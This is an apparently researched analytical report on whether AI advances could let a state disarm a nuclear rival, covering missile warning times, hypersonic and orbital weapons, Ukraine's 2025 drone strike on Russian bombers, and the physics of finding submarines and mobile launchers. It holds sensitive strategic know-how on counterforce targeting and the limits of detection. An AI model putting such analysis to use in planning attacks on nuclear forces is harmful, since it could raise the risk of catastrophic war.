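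Even 28 minutes leaves little time for a decision, because warning crews have to check that the sensors are right, and officers have to reach the president and explain the options. Another Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer*, on nuclear command and control, reports that analysts expect the president to have less than 10 minutes to take in the information and choose. If the other steps took as long in a ten-minute attack as in a thirty-minute one, the missiles would land before the president heard about them.

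### Fast missiles from nearby submarines

Satellites can detect a submarine missile on a flattened path, but it could still defeat launch on warning by arriving quickly. In 1992 the physicists Gronlund and Wright calculated in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs* that existing American and former Soviet submarine missiles could attack bomber bases this way from up to about 2,000 km, and possibly 3,000 km. But a flatter path makes a missile less accurate, and they concluded that attacking hardened targets would require a warhead that could manoeuvre as it came down. The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) had judged Soviet submarine missiles unlikely to be used against such targets. Americans had worried about flattened paths mainly because of the danger to bombers and command centres.

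Pimpale is more optimistic about the attacker's chances, arguing that missiles have become more accurate since then and better able to fly such paths. In his longer study, they reach targets 3,000 km inland in 10 minutes, but his later article gives only 2,000 km for the same time. The shorter distance fits Gronlund and Wright's findings better. Either would leave little time for a decision, but Pimpale says shortening the warning time is the part of a disarming strike that depends least on AI. The United States and Russia have had most of what this requires for years.

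It is also unclear how much a state would be hurt by losing its warning of an attack. A 1981 US presidential directive said the country would not rely on launching missiles irrevocably on warning, though it should be ready to launch its bombers. In 1997 a White House official said the policy was to confirm actual nuclear explosions before retaliating. Russia's 2024 policy allows nuclear use on reliable information about a massive attack crossing its border, and a Chinese military document describes launching before enemy warheads land. Pimpale suspects that in practice all three countries would probably wait for at least one explosion. A government that waits has already accepted that it may lose many silo missiles, so losing its warning would hurt it less, provided it has submarines or other weapons to retaliate with.

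### Cruise missiles and stealth bombers

A cruise missile flies like a small pilotless aircraft. It can stay low enough to avoid distant radars, and Pimpale says no current warning system can detect its heat from space. Cruise missiles are therefore among the hardest weapons in service to detect, but most are slow. At 900 km/h, one would take about an hour and forty minutes to fly 1,500 km. Many air-defence systems can also shoot them down, so an attacker might have to send many missiles.

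A large attack is harder to keep secret. Suppose an attacker sends *n* missiles and each has an independent chance *q* of being noticed in time for the victim to react. The chance that nobody notices any of them is

*(1 − q)ⁿ*.

If the attacker sends one missile at each of America's 400 silos and each missile has a 1 per cent chance of being detected, the whole attack has less than a 2 per cent chance of going undetected. If each missile's chance of being detected is 0.1 per cent, that figure rises to about 67 per cent. Both calculations assume that detections are independent, but in practice they would not be, since a gap in radar coverage could hide a whole group of missiles. A government might also dismiss a single detection as an error, or at least not fire nuclear weapons because of it. But it could send up its bombers, and a state with mobile launchers could start moving them out of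 garrison, without committing itself to war.

Stealth bombers carry more weapons than a cruise missile and reflect little radar energy. But low-frequency radars have made them easier to detect. Pimpale knows of no recent case in which an American bomber flew over well-defended enemy territory. The closest case was the 2025 attack on Iran's nuclear sites, but Iran's air defences were already badly damaged, and fighters went in first to attack what remained. In a surprise nuclear attack, sending fighters ahead would warn the victim.

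An attacker could combine several of these weapons. Pimpale summarises a 2006 article in which the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press worked out how the United States might disarm Russia with submarine missiles, cruise missiles and bombers, followed minutes later by land-based missiles. They listed 799 targets, including silos, airfields and the garrisons of mobile launchers, and allowed 2,890 warheads, between three and four for each. They thought Russia's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand the attack and respond, by which time most of their weapons would be destroyed.

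Pimpale thinks the plan would still work much as before, though Russia's improved air defences would probably rule out the bombers. The United States now has only about 1,770 warheads deployed, some 1,100 fewer than the plan used. It could bring more out of storage, which would take time and might be noticed, or rely on greater accuracy to use fewer warheads per target. Submarines on patrol could carry out only part of the attack. Pimpale puts the usual number at sea at eight or nine, which would carry 640 to 900 warheads in total at 80 to 100 each. The United States would have to send out more submarines or use weapons that take longer to arrive for much of the attack.

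### Hypersonic gliders

A rocket carries a hypersonic glider into or above the upper atmosphere and releases it. The glider then glides towards its target at more than five times the speed of sound and can turn along the way. Physicists have challenged two claims that promoters of these weapons often make, that they are much faster than existing missiles and that they are nearly invisible.

Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, built a computer model based on an experimental American glider. In the model, a glider that starts its glide at 6 km a second loses half its speed to air resistance over the next 6,000 km. Over intercontinental distances, it arrives slightly sooner than a ballistic missile on an ordinary high arc, but later than one that uses the same rocket on a flattened path. A state that only wanted to reduce warning time would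 therefore do better with the older technology, a ballistic missile, on a flattened path.

Gliders spend longer below the radar horizon, so ground radars may not detect one until it is within a few hundred kilometres. But friction with the air makes it extremely hot, and Tracy and Wright calculated that America's older warning satellites could detect such a glider for the first 19 minutes of its glide, covering about three-quarters of its maximum range. The newer satellites could follow it for almost the entire glide.

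Candler and Leyva (2022), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, disputed this. They simulated the airflow in more detail and found the glider much dimmer, partly because Tracy and Wright had assumed the wrong angle of flight. In their results, it is too dim for the older satellites to detect, though the newer ones can still see it. The disagreement therefore makes little difference to a country with modern American sensors, but it could matter a good deal to one with poorer satellites. Neither comparison shows how well Russia or China would do at detecting it.

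Even a dim glider is launched on a large rocket, and satellites would detect the launch. The Congressional Research Service says the United States would probably know that a glider was on its way but be unable to predict its path. Not knowing the path might delay a response to one or two gliders, because the victim could not tell whether they were heading for a missile field or a military base elsewhere. It would matter much less in a disarming attack, because satellites would detect hundreds of launches within a short time.

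Gliders are better at avoiding interceptors. Wright and Tracy, in *Hypersonic Weapons* (2023), note that the main American long-range interceptors work only above about 100 km, while gliders spend much of their flight below 50 km. Shorter-range defences can operate in the atmosphere, but each protects a small area, and a glider must stay well above five times the speed of sound to evade the best of them. A ballistic missile carrying a manoeuvring warhead can often do the same job as well or better. Wright and Tracy cite an American government estimate that gliders could cost a third more than such missiles.

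Russia's nuclear glider, Avangard, also requires many missiles for a large attack. Its SS-19 booster can carry six ordinary warheads but reportedly only one Avangard. Even if Russia put a glider on each of its 324 land-based launchers, it would have too few to aim one at each of the 400 American silos. With six ordinary warheads apiece, 67 missiles could carry enough for all 400. Some American analysts think Russia could use Avangard against a few critical targets at the start of a war. Russia presents it as a way to penetrate American defences in a retaliatory strike, for which a small number might be enough.

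### Attack from orbit

In the early 1960s most long-range warning radars in North America faced north, because Soviet missiles would take the shortest route over the Arctic. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1962 that "global missiles" could come from other directions and had made warning systems unimportant, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet Union then built the Fractional Orbital Bombardment System, which put a warhead into low orbit and used a rocket to bring it down before it had circled the Earth. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit, but Moscow argued that a warhead which completed only a fraction of an orbit did not break it.

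Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War* says the Soviet Union built 18 silos for its fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) and activated the first unit in August 1969. In *China's New Hypersonic Capability*, Sidharth Kaushal and Sam Cranny-Evans of RUSI, a British defence institute, explain that the missile was less accurate than an ordinary intercontinental missile and carried a smaller warhead. It suited attacks on bomber bases and command centres, soft targets that an attacker wants to hit early. Eighteen missiles could have done serious damage at the start of a war, but they were far too few and too inaccurate to destroy the American silos. Infrared satellites soon removed part of the surprise as well, because they could detect a launch before the warhead crossed the radar horizon.

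China revived the idea in July 2021, when it launched a glider on an orbital rocket. The weapon flew about 40,000 km in more than 100 minutes, according to a Pentagon report quoted in International Business Times' *China's Exotic Orbital Weapon Covered Longest Distance With Record Flight Duration*. Beijing called it a routine test of a reusable spacecraft. *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says* (Bugos, 2021) cites American intelligence sources who said the glider landed within about two dozen miles of its target.

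Kaushal and Cranny-Evans infer from this miss that the weapon is probably for retaliation against cities, since it could not destroy a silo. But a miss of two dozen miles could spare most cities too, and an early test is little guide to a finished weapon's accuracy. China's fear of American missile defences, which they also cite, is a better reason to think the weapon is for retaliation. The Pentagon said in 2024 that China was probably developing an orbital system partly because of that fear (The Washington Times, 2024).

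The Chinese explanation of the test shows how orbital weapons might confuse a victim. Satellites go up all the time, so a single launch could be mistaken for one. A few such weapons might therefore get close to a command centre or bomber base before anyone was sure what they were. But the attacker could not expect rivals to mistake hundreds of launches for ordinary satellites. The southern route is also much longer than the northern one, so the attacker would have to launch these weapons well before its other missiles for everything to arrive together.

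A state could avoid the visible launch by keeping weapons in orbit permanently. Pimpale thinks orbital weapons could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, but he regards secrecy as essential and discovery as extremely dangerous. The deployment would also plainly violate the Outer Space Treaty. The attacker would need many more weapons than targets, because a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and is within reach of any particular target for only a small part of that time. If one weapon in ten were in the right place when the attack began, the attacker would need 4,000 in orbit to hit 400 silos once each.

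### Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases

The most successful recent surprise attack on part of a nuclear force used small, cheap drones with conventional explosives. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched them from inside Russia against air bases that housed long-range bombers. Ukraine said it had prepared the operation, called Spider's Web, for a year and a half. Russia had been using the bombers to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities and infrastructure, so Ukraine had a good reason to attack them that was unrelated to disarming Russia's nuclear deterrent.

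Ukraine gave a figure of 41 aircraft, which some reports treated as the number hit and others as the number destroyed. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes* (2025) reports a senior NATO official's estimate. Other counts rely on imagery. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* examines satellite pictures and drone footage, and Tochnyi, an open-source investigation site, made its own count of bombers. Liang's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (2025) compares such imagery with statements by foreign officials.

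| Source of the count | Aircraft hit or damaged | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's security service | 41 | not separated in its main claim |
| NATO official, in Novaya Gazeta Europe | 40 | 10 to 13 |
| US officials, in Liang | no figure | around 10 |
| The Insider | up to 23 | 15 |
| Liang | no figure | about 12, including 11 bombers |
| Tochnyi | possibly more than those destroyed | 11 bombers |

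Liang and Tochnyi agree that Ukraine destroyed seven Tu-95 bombers and four Tu-22M3s, which have a shorter range. The twelfth aircraft in Liang's count was a cargo plane. Liang found no evidence that Ukraine had destroyed any Tu-160s, Russia's other type of long-range nuclear bomber, though Ukraine claimed to have attacked them. The Federation of American Scientists had estimated, with significant uncertainty, that Russia had 52 Tu-95s in service. If that estimate is right, Ukraine destroyed about 13 per cent of them and perhaps put others out of action for a while.

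This was a remarkable result for small drones, but bombers parked on an airfield are about the easiest nuclear forces to attack. A bomber is large, visible from space, and unable to leave unless somebody warns the crew in time. Its skin is thin and it may be full of fuel, so a drone carrying only a small explosive can ruin it. At one of the bases, drones also hit an earth-covered shelter, where Tochnyi found only superficial burn marks. A missile silo is much harder to damage than such a shelter.

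Even with complete surprise, the attack did not succeed at every base. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) lists five target bases and says the strike on one failed because the munitions exploded on the way. Liang reports that all the aircraft confirmed as destroyed were at two bases. Ukraine could still count this as a great success, since every bomber it destroyed was one fewer to fire cruise missiles, but an attacker trying to disarm Russia would have had to worry about the bases where the attack achieved little.

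A future drone attack could exceed the 13 per cent figure, since Ukraine was much poorer than Russia and had to improvise. A state with a large lead in AI and industry could send more drones, and AI might help drones without human pilots pick out the vulnerable parts of an aircraft. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, publicly asked how the United States would cope with a similar attack. But even if drones had destroyed every bomber in Russia, it would still have had its land-based and submarine missiles, with roughly 1,600 warheads.

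### Weapons placed in advance

Spider's Web worked because the drones were already close to their targets when Russia found out about them. A state could in theory place nuclear weapons near their targets in the same way. Such an attack could cut warning almost to zero and bypass missile defences, and Pimpale counts it among the most decisive methods. No state has publicly demonstrated anything like it on the scale a disarming strike would need.

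An attacker that hid nuclear weapons on a rival's soil would have to keep them secret for months or years before the attack, whereas a cruise missile has to avoid detection for only an hour or two. If the attacker hid 400 weapons and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of being discovered per year, the rival would have about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one within a year. The rival could dismiss a strange radar track as a fault, but a hidden nuclear weapon would be hard to explain away. It might respond by raising its alert level, dispersing its forces or attacking first. It could also seize the attacker's warheads.

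These weapons would be most useful against fixed targets such as silos, but silos are numerous and guarded, and the attacker would need a weapon close enough to destroy each one. Submarines at sea would be out of reach, and mobile launchers might have moved by the time the order to attack came.

### Swarms of tiny drones

Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines billions of mouse-sized drones that would overcome this last difficulty by searching for the weapons. Nobody has yet demonstrated such a system. Warning satellites would not detect drones so small, and air defences could not shoot down billions of them. If the drones worked as he imagines, they would come closer than any other proposal to being impossible to detect or stop.

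A drone a tenth as long as an ordinary one has room for only about a thousandth of the battery and explosive. Ukraine's much larger drones barely marked an earth-covered shelter, so tiny ones could not blast their way into a silo. They would have to disable the missile or its equipment more subtly, without the crews noticing until it was too late to launch. They would also be useless against a submarine several hundred feet underwater.

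Larger numbers of drones would also be harder to keep secret. If each of a billion drones had a one-in-a-million chance of being found and recognised, the rival would find about a thousand. It might not understand the whole plan, but it would know that someone was sending tiny machines towards its nuclear forces. Better AI could make the drones more capable and perhaps harder to recognise, but their energy would still be limited, and rock and seawater would still impede radio signals.

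### What a perfect surprise would leave

Pimpale's strongest case is an attack in peacetime. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrison, their bombers on airfields, and many of their submarines in port. If every weapon arrived without warning and worked, the attacker could destroy all of these without any new way of finding them, and only the submarines at sea would remain.

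Such an attack would still fall far short of disarming the United States, whose submarines at sea would have hundreds of warheads. Their missiles take about twelve minutes to launch, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, compared with two for silo missiles, but the submarines would not have to fire before the attack landed, and their crews could wait for hours or days.

China has been more exposed. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite modelling from around 2021 in which China, if caught by surprise, had only a 10 per cent chance of retaliating effectively against at least three American cities. Its submarines were noisy and had to pass through well-known straits, and its silos were vulnerable. Since then China has roughly tripled its stockpile, from the low 200s in 2020 to about 620 warheads, and built hundreds of new silos and better warning systems. The 10 per cent figure is therefore probably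 too low now, but undetected delivery would threaten the improvements that depend on launching silo missiles before they are hit.

An attacker that knew every depot where India, Pakistan and North Korea store their warheads might destroy most of those arsenals without having to hit hundreds of silos. But it would have to be sure that it had found every depot and that nobody had moved the warheads. Britain's one submarine on patrol could still retaliate after a surprise attack.

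## Can AI find and destroy hidden submarines and mobile launchers?

To escape retaliation, an attacker would also have to find the submarines on patrol and any mobile launchers that had left their garrisons, and destroy them before they fired.

Lieber and Press, who worked out the 2006 plan for disarming Russia, argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology is making it harder for states to protect and hide their nuclear weapons. More accurate warheads threaten hardened silos, while better remote sensing (detection from a distance by satellites, drones and other instruments) threatens submarines and mobile launchers.

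### What accuracy has done to silos

In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press report modelling in which a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. The chance rose because submarine navigation and missile guidance improved. If warheads succeed or fail independently, an attacker in 1985 would have needed about 25 of them for a 90 per cent chance of destroying one silo. Lieber and Press conclude that a plausible strike could now destroy a force of 200 hardened silos.

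Missiles in silos are more likely to survive in some other models. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* reports simulations in which 100 to 200 American missiles survive an attack in their silos, even on the most pessimistic assumptions. With 400 silos, each missile has a 25 to 50 per cent chance of surviving. Both results could be right, because Lieber and Press's figures are for American warheads, while the simulations are of an attack on the United States.

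Accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads. The distance at which an explosion destroys a silo grows roughly with the cube root of its yield, so a warhead that lands ten times closer needs only a thousandth of the yield. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that an attack on America's silos with current warheads might kill between one and seven million people, mostly through fallout. They estimate that the same attack with warheads a thousandth as powerful might kill 10,000 to 40,000.

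Lieber and Press say low-yield weapons can already destroy their targets in some cases. Fetter and Sankaran describe a further step, in which warheads land within a few metres of their targets. They think this would require new navigation instruments and warheads that can steer during descent. An attacker would still need large warheads for bomber bases and buried command posts, so they expect a full attack on American forces to kill several million people.

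Accuracy is of little use if the attacker doesn't know where the target is. Lieber and Press point out that the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, reply that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for thinking American submarines are becoming vulnerable. Both claims can be true, because Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and operated from less favorable geography.

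### Listening for submarines

Because seawater blocks radar, navies mainly search for submarines by sound. Sound slows as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up deeper down as the pressure rises. These changes bend it back towards the slowest layer, where some low-frequency sound stays trapped and can travel hundreds of miles.

Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, describe how the United States tracked Soviet submarines. The Navy laid a network of underwater microphones called SOSUS, which showed roughly where a submarine was. Aircraft and quiet attack submarines then went to find it. Early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines carrying them had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten America. American submarines waited there and sometimes followed a Soviet submarine for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines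 collided at least three times with Soviet ones they were trailing.

In the 1970s the Soviet Union built submarines whose missiles could reach America from waters near home, where the Soviet navy could protect the submarines. These waters were too shallow for sound to travel as it did in the deep ocean. The United States responded with ships towing long lines of microphones, and it reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said the Navy could identify individual Soviet submarines and had its own submarines following those at sea.

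This is the best historical evidence that hidden submarines can be found. Civilian experts at the time thought such tracking was impossible, and they went on thinking so for years because the successes were secret. Experts who now say that submarines are safe could be making the same mistake. But nobody ever tested whether the Navy could have sunk all the submarines it was following before any fired. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked.

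Submarines have also become quieter since then. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its strength falls with the square of the distance, so a submarine that makes a hundredth of the noise is audible at only a tenth of the range. In the trapped layer, where sound spreads mostly sideways, the range would fall to a hundredth. Quietening therefore shortens the range most for the long-distance listening that made SOSUS so useful. A searcher can send out its own pulses and listen for the echoes, but the submarine may hear them, which would alert the victim.

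Sam Winter-Levy says in his interview with 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide. But the collisions of 1970 happened because one submarine had found the other, so collisions alone don't show whether hiding or detection has the advantage.

### Searching with satellites and magnetic sensors

Pimpale would start the search from space, using radar and laser satellites that he expects AI to make affordable. Detecting the signal is a bigger obstacle than the cost.

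A radar satellite can look for the waves that a moving submarine raises on the surface, though it cannot detect the submarine directly. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these waves are 10 to 20 centimetres high when the submarine is shallow and fast. A satellite might detect them if it concentrated on a small patch of sea, but the operator would first have to know which patch, because the radar's resolution is about ten times worse when it scans a wide area. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves, so adding more satellites would not help to find it.

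Lasers can penetrate the surface because blue-green light travels through water better than most other light, but it still fades fast. If the water absorbs or scatters 3 per cent of the light in each metre, about one part in 440 would remain after travelling to a submarine 100 metres down and back, before other losses. At 200 metres, about one part in 200,000 would remain. Doubling the laser's power would add only about 11 metres to its search depth. Clouds would also block the laser light.

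Magnetic sensors detect the disturbance that a submarine's steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field. The disturbance falls with the cube of the distance, so a sensor must be a thousand times more sensitive to detect a submarine ten times farther away. Researchers are developing extremely sensitive quantum magnetometers, but natural variations in the Earth's field are many orders of magnitude larger than the smallest signals these can measure. Better algorithms might remove some of that background. Fetter and Sankaran assume that engineers solve the problem and build a reliable sensor with a range of 5 kilometres. They then calculate how many an attacker would need to search the 300 million square kilometres in which an American submarine can patrol within range of Russia.

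| Type of search | Sensors needed |
|---|---|
| Watch the whole area continuously | millions of floating sensors |
| Scan it once a day from the air | 10,000 drones flying all the time |
| Scan it once a day from under water | 100,000 underwater drones |

The first row looks out of reach, but a country with the industrial growth that some writers expect from AI might manage the second, which would give it a daily snapshot. A submarine moving at 5 knots can travel more than 200 kilometres in a day, so something would have to follow each submarine once it was found. Fetter and Sankaran think only a nuclear-powered underwater drone would have the speed and endurance to do this. They also expect the hunted side to release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys for each submarine.

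The size of the ocean protects American submarines much more than it protects Russian ones. The Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk together cover about 3 million square kilometres. If Russia kept its submarines there, scanning both seas daily would take about 100 aerial drones or 1,000 underwater ones, by the same calculation. But Russia could shoot down drones flying low over its home waters, and if it saw them there, it would know that somebody was searching for its submarines.

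The best way to find a modern submarine may be to follow it from port rather than search the ocean for it. Long and Green report that American submarines could detect Soviet ones as they left port and follow them from there. A leader in AI could try the same with large numbers of underwater drones outside a rival's few submarine bases. The drones would have to keep up with the submarines for months, and the rival would have a strong reason to sweep the approaches to its ports. DARPA, the American military research agency, has tested a long-range underwater drone called Manta Ray. Fetter and Sankaran say it might one day help track submarines, but that nobody has proved such a system in operation.

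### What AI could add under water

AI could help by combining signals too weak to be useful alone. Suppose a submarine's signal is a tenth as strong as the background noise at each sensor. If the noise at each sensor is independent, combining *n* sensors improves the ratio of signal to noise by

*√n*.

A hundred sensors would make the signal as strong as the noise. With 2,500, the signal would be five times as strong as the noise, enough for a fairly confident detection. If the signal started at a hundredth of the noise, the searcher would need 250,000 sensors for the same confidence.

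All of those sensors would have to be close enough to receive a signal from the same submarine. Combining them also helps less when they pick up the same noise, such as a storm or a passing cargo ship. Machine learning could also help with this noise. *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?*, an essay on an online forum, describes software that predicts what the ocean should sound like, including its waves and marine life, and compares the prediction with what the sensors record. A submarine might then show up as a small difference. This would improve on listening for the submarine's own noise, but it depends on predicting the ocean's sound very accurately.

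False alarms also make the search harder. If a searcher divides 300 million square kilometres of ocean into patches of 100 square kilometres, it has 3 million patches to check. A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 per patch per day would produce 300 false alarms a day, while only eight or nine American missile submarines are usually at sea. If AI cut the rate to one in a million, there would be about three false alarms a day, few enough for aircraft to investigate. A large improvement in software could therefore make an existing sensor network much more useful, although the network would still miss any submarine whose signal never reached a sensor.

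A submarine's slowness makes it vulnerable once an attacker knows where it is. At 5 knots, it travels less than 5 kilometres during the half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile. The attacker's success therefore depends heavily on finding every submarine and knowing all their positions at the same moment.

According to Winter-Levy, a recent paper by the naval analyst Tom Stefanick works through the moves and countermoves available to each side and concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. Winter-Levy also doubts that the searching side will succeed, for similar reasons. The oceans are getting noisier and submarines quieter. Most underwater drones have little endurance and cannot communicate far without giving themselves away. A rival could sabotage sensors in contested waters or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater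 loudspeaker.

This conclusion seems well supported for American submarines. It is less certain for Russian and Chinese ones, which have less room to hide and have been easier to hear. The 20-year figure also depends on the pace of research, and a tenfold speed-up like the one Pruet and colleagues imagine would shorten it. But faster research would not change how light fades in water or how flat the sea is above a deep submarine, so searchers would still need to rely on sound, magnetism or some effect that nobody has yet found a way to use.

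### How far a launcher can move

Mobile launchers are easier to observe than submarines, since radar works on land, but they move faster. If a launcher can travel in any direction at speed *v*, then after time *t* it could be anywhere in a circle with an area of

*π(vt)²*.

The table below assumes a speed of 40 kilometres an hour.

| Time since the last sighting | Distance it could have driven | Area it could be in |
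|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 160 km | 80,000 km² |
| 48 minutes | 32 km | 3,200 km² |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 km² |
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 km² |

The first row matches the average gap between visits by SkySat, a commercial constellation of 21 imaging satellites, which Fetter and Sankaran say passes over a target six times a day. Its owner, Planet, plans up to 30 visits a day, which would give the second row. The third row is about the flight time of an intercontinental missile, so an attacker that knew the launcher's exact position when firing would still face that much uncertainty about it when the missile arrived.

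Real launchers can reach fewer places than the table suggests. Long and Green note that the Soviet SS-25 weighed more than 100 tons, so it could use only certain roads and areas. If rough ground kept it on one road, then after half an hour the attacker would have to cover a strip 40 kilometres long instead of a whole circle.

The attacker could cover the whole area with nuclear explosions. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take several to a dozen warheads for each launcher confined to a single road, and at least several dozen if the launcher could choose among roads or drive off them. For 100 launchers, a dozen each would be 1,200 warheads, about two-thirds of those the United States has deployed, and several dozen each would be more than it has deployed.

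An attacker could instead keep watching the launcher and send its new position to the missile in flight. The United States has not given its nuclear missiles this ability, because an enemy might interfere with the signal or even divert the warhead. Today's ballistic warheads also cannot change course after the rocket releases them, about 10 minutes into the flight. If the flight took 25 minutes, the launcher would have another 15 minutes to drive, enough to travel 10 kilometres. The attacker would need new missiles as well as new satellites to take full advantage of continuous tracking.

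### Watching the roads from space

Ordinary imaging satellites need daylight and clear skies, and Fetter and Sankaran say that both are present over land only about 30 per cent of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud. One type makes detailed pictures of the ground, while another detects moving vehicles by how their motion changes the returning signal. Detecting moving vehicles is difficult from orbit because the satellite itself moves much faster than any truck.

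In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers. Fetter and Sankaran summarise its results. The system would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years, and could have taken detailed images of a given place only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would have required 88 satellites, with each extra one costing roughly $1 billion. Congress had already cancelled an earlier programme because of its cost.

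Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5 million to $10 million each, but each can search only about a hundredth as much ground as the satellites in the 2007 study. An attacker would need about 8,800 of them to match the search rate of 88 large ones. They would cost $44 billion to $88 billion, which ranges from about half the old price to no saving. Mass production would probably lower the price further, and a superpower could afford even the full amount.

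Pimpale's case is strongest on mobile launchers. He argues that satellites and AI image analysis could locate most of a rival's launchers even after they had dispersed. Frequent observation is already affordable, and savings from AI could make it nearly continuous. This would still fall well short of locating every launcher, and he relies on missile defence to deal with the rest.

### Telling launchers from trucks

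This many satellites would produce far more images than people could examine, so the searcher would need AI to pick out the launchers. Winter-Levy thinks AI suits this task well. China shows its launchers in public parades, and analysts know roughly how they look, how fast they drive and how much they weigh, so programmers have plenty of material to train a recognition system. Such a system could make the area an attacker must search and bombard orders of magnitude smaller.

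Heavy trucks far outnumber launchers, though. Suppose a country has 100 launchers among 200,000 heavy trucks. A program that recognises 99 per cent of the launchers and mistakes one truck in a thousand for a launcher would flag 99 launchers and 200 trucks. The attacker would have to use warheads on about 300 vehicles and would still miss one launcher.

The program might also overestimate its own accuracy. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force experiment, reported in 2021, with a program that had learned to recognise a single missile viewed at a slant. When testers gave it images of several missiles from almost directly above, it was right 25 per cent of the time but estimated its success rate at 90 per cent. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the 25 per cent figure is a poor guide to what a program could do today. The overestimate is more worrying, because a government has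 no wartime data against which to check a program's estimate of its accuracy.

Combining more than one kind of evidence would reduce such errors. A launcher, unlike most ordinary trucks, usually travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards. Its crew may also use the radio, but Long and Green report that satellites that detect radio signals could locate a transmitter only to within several kilometres, unless analysts could understand the messages.

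### The hunt for Iraq's Scuds

Sceptics often cite the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The American-led coalition flew about 1,500 missions against the launchers without a single confirmed kill, even though it controlled the sky and the launchers had only a limited area to hide in.

Long and Green call the Scud hunt a misleading comparison. American intelligence had done almost nothing beforehand to learn where the Iraqi launchers went, but it had studied Soviet launchers for years. Iraqi crews communicated by telephone line or courier, so the Americans could intercept little. A Scud weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, which makes it easier to move and harder to detect. The pilots took fewer risks than they would have taken against nuclear missiles that could reach the United States, and they had to hit the launchers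 with conventional bombs.

Nuclear weapons would have made up for some uncertainty about a launcher's position. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), Lieber and Press compare the most powerful American conventional bomb, equivalent to 3 to 5 tons of TNT, with the smallest American nuclear weapon, at about 300 tons. The nuclear weapon would destroy a launcher at roughly four times the distance, because blast radius grows with the cube root of explosive yield.

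The technology has also improved a great deal. By the time Long and Green wrote, the United States had stealth drones that could circle for long periods over countries with weak air defences. It could locate a telephone within moments by combining signals intercepted by aircraft, satellites and ground stations. It also had battlefield sensors that detect passing vehicles by their vibration, heat or magnetism and are small enough to disguise as rocks. These technologies would be much more useful against North Korea than against Russia or China, which could shoot down many of the drones. Even Iran obtained one of the stealth drones after it crashed there in 2011.

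The evidence that America could track Soviet mobile missiles is weaker than the evidence on submarines. Long and Green cite Russian and American accounts of successful interceptions, but the relevant pages of an official history remain blacked out. The Reagan administration also funded a stealth drone to follow the launchers, which the government cancelled after the Cold War. The official goal in the 1980s was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force. That would have been valuable for limiting damage, but even destroying 75 per cent would have left one launcher in four.

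### What the hiders can do

FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) treats mobile missiles and the hunt for them as evolving together. The physicist Thomas MacDonald has studied both sides of this competition. His MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek* (2022), examines remote sensing and strategic stability, and a more recent paper looks at ways to defeat the tracking of mobile launchers.

Nikita Lalwani described several of these countermeasures to 80,000 Hours. A state can hang netting over its roads or build decoys that look and move like launchers. In a crisis it could attack the satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage, although that would be very provocative. Its launchers could also drive faster. The search area grows with the square of a launcher's speed, so driving 50 per cent faster more than doubles it. A state that builds nine convincing decoys for each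 launcher makes the attacker find and hit ten times as many targets.

These measures are much simpler technically than the satellites they defeat. But the state must put them in place in time, and a decoy that looks right in a photograph may have the wrong heat or radar signature. Lieber and Press accept that many countries could make their forces much harder to destroy, given enough time and motivation.

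Disguising launchers as ordinary vehicles can be easier than making other things look like launchers. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the Soviet Union worked in the 1980s on a mobile missile carried in what looked like a common lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. With hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads, a searcher could not have identified it from even the sharpest satellite picture and would have needed another clue, such as repeated visits to a missile base.

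Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI will improve deception as well as detection, and that some search problems may remain intractable for even the best AI. A problem is intractable in this sense if the computing needed to solve it grows far faster than the size of the problem. For example, if 20 identical lorries drive into a network of tunnels and 20 drive out, there are more than two billion billion ways to match those that entered with those that left. A good program could rule out most of these from the timing. But if two lorries look exactly alike and could each have come from either entrance, a better computer would not help, because the images lack the information needed to tell them apart.

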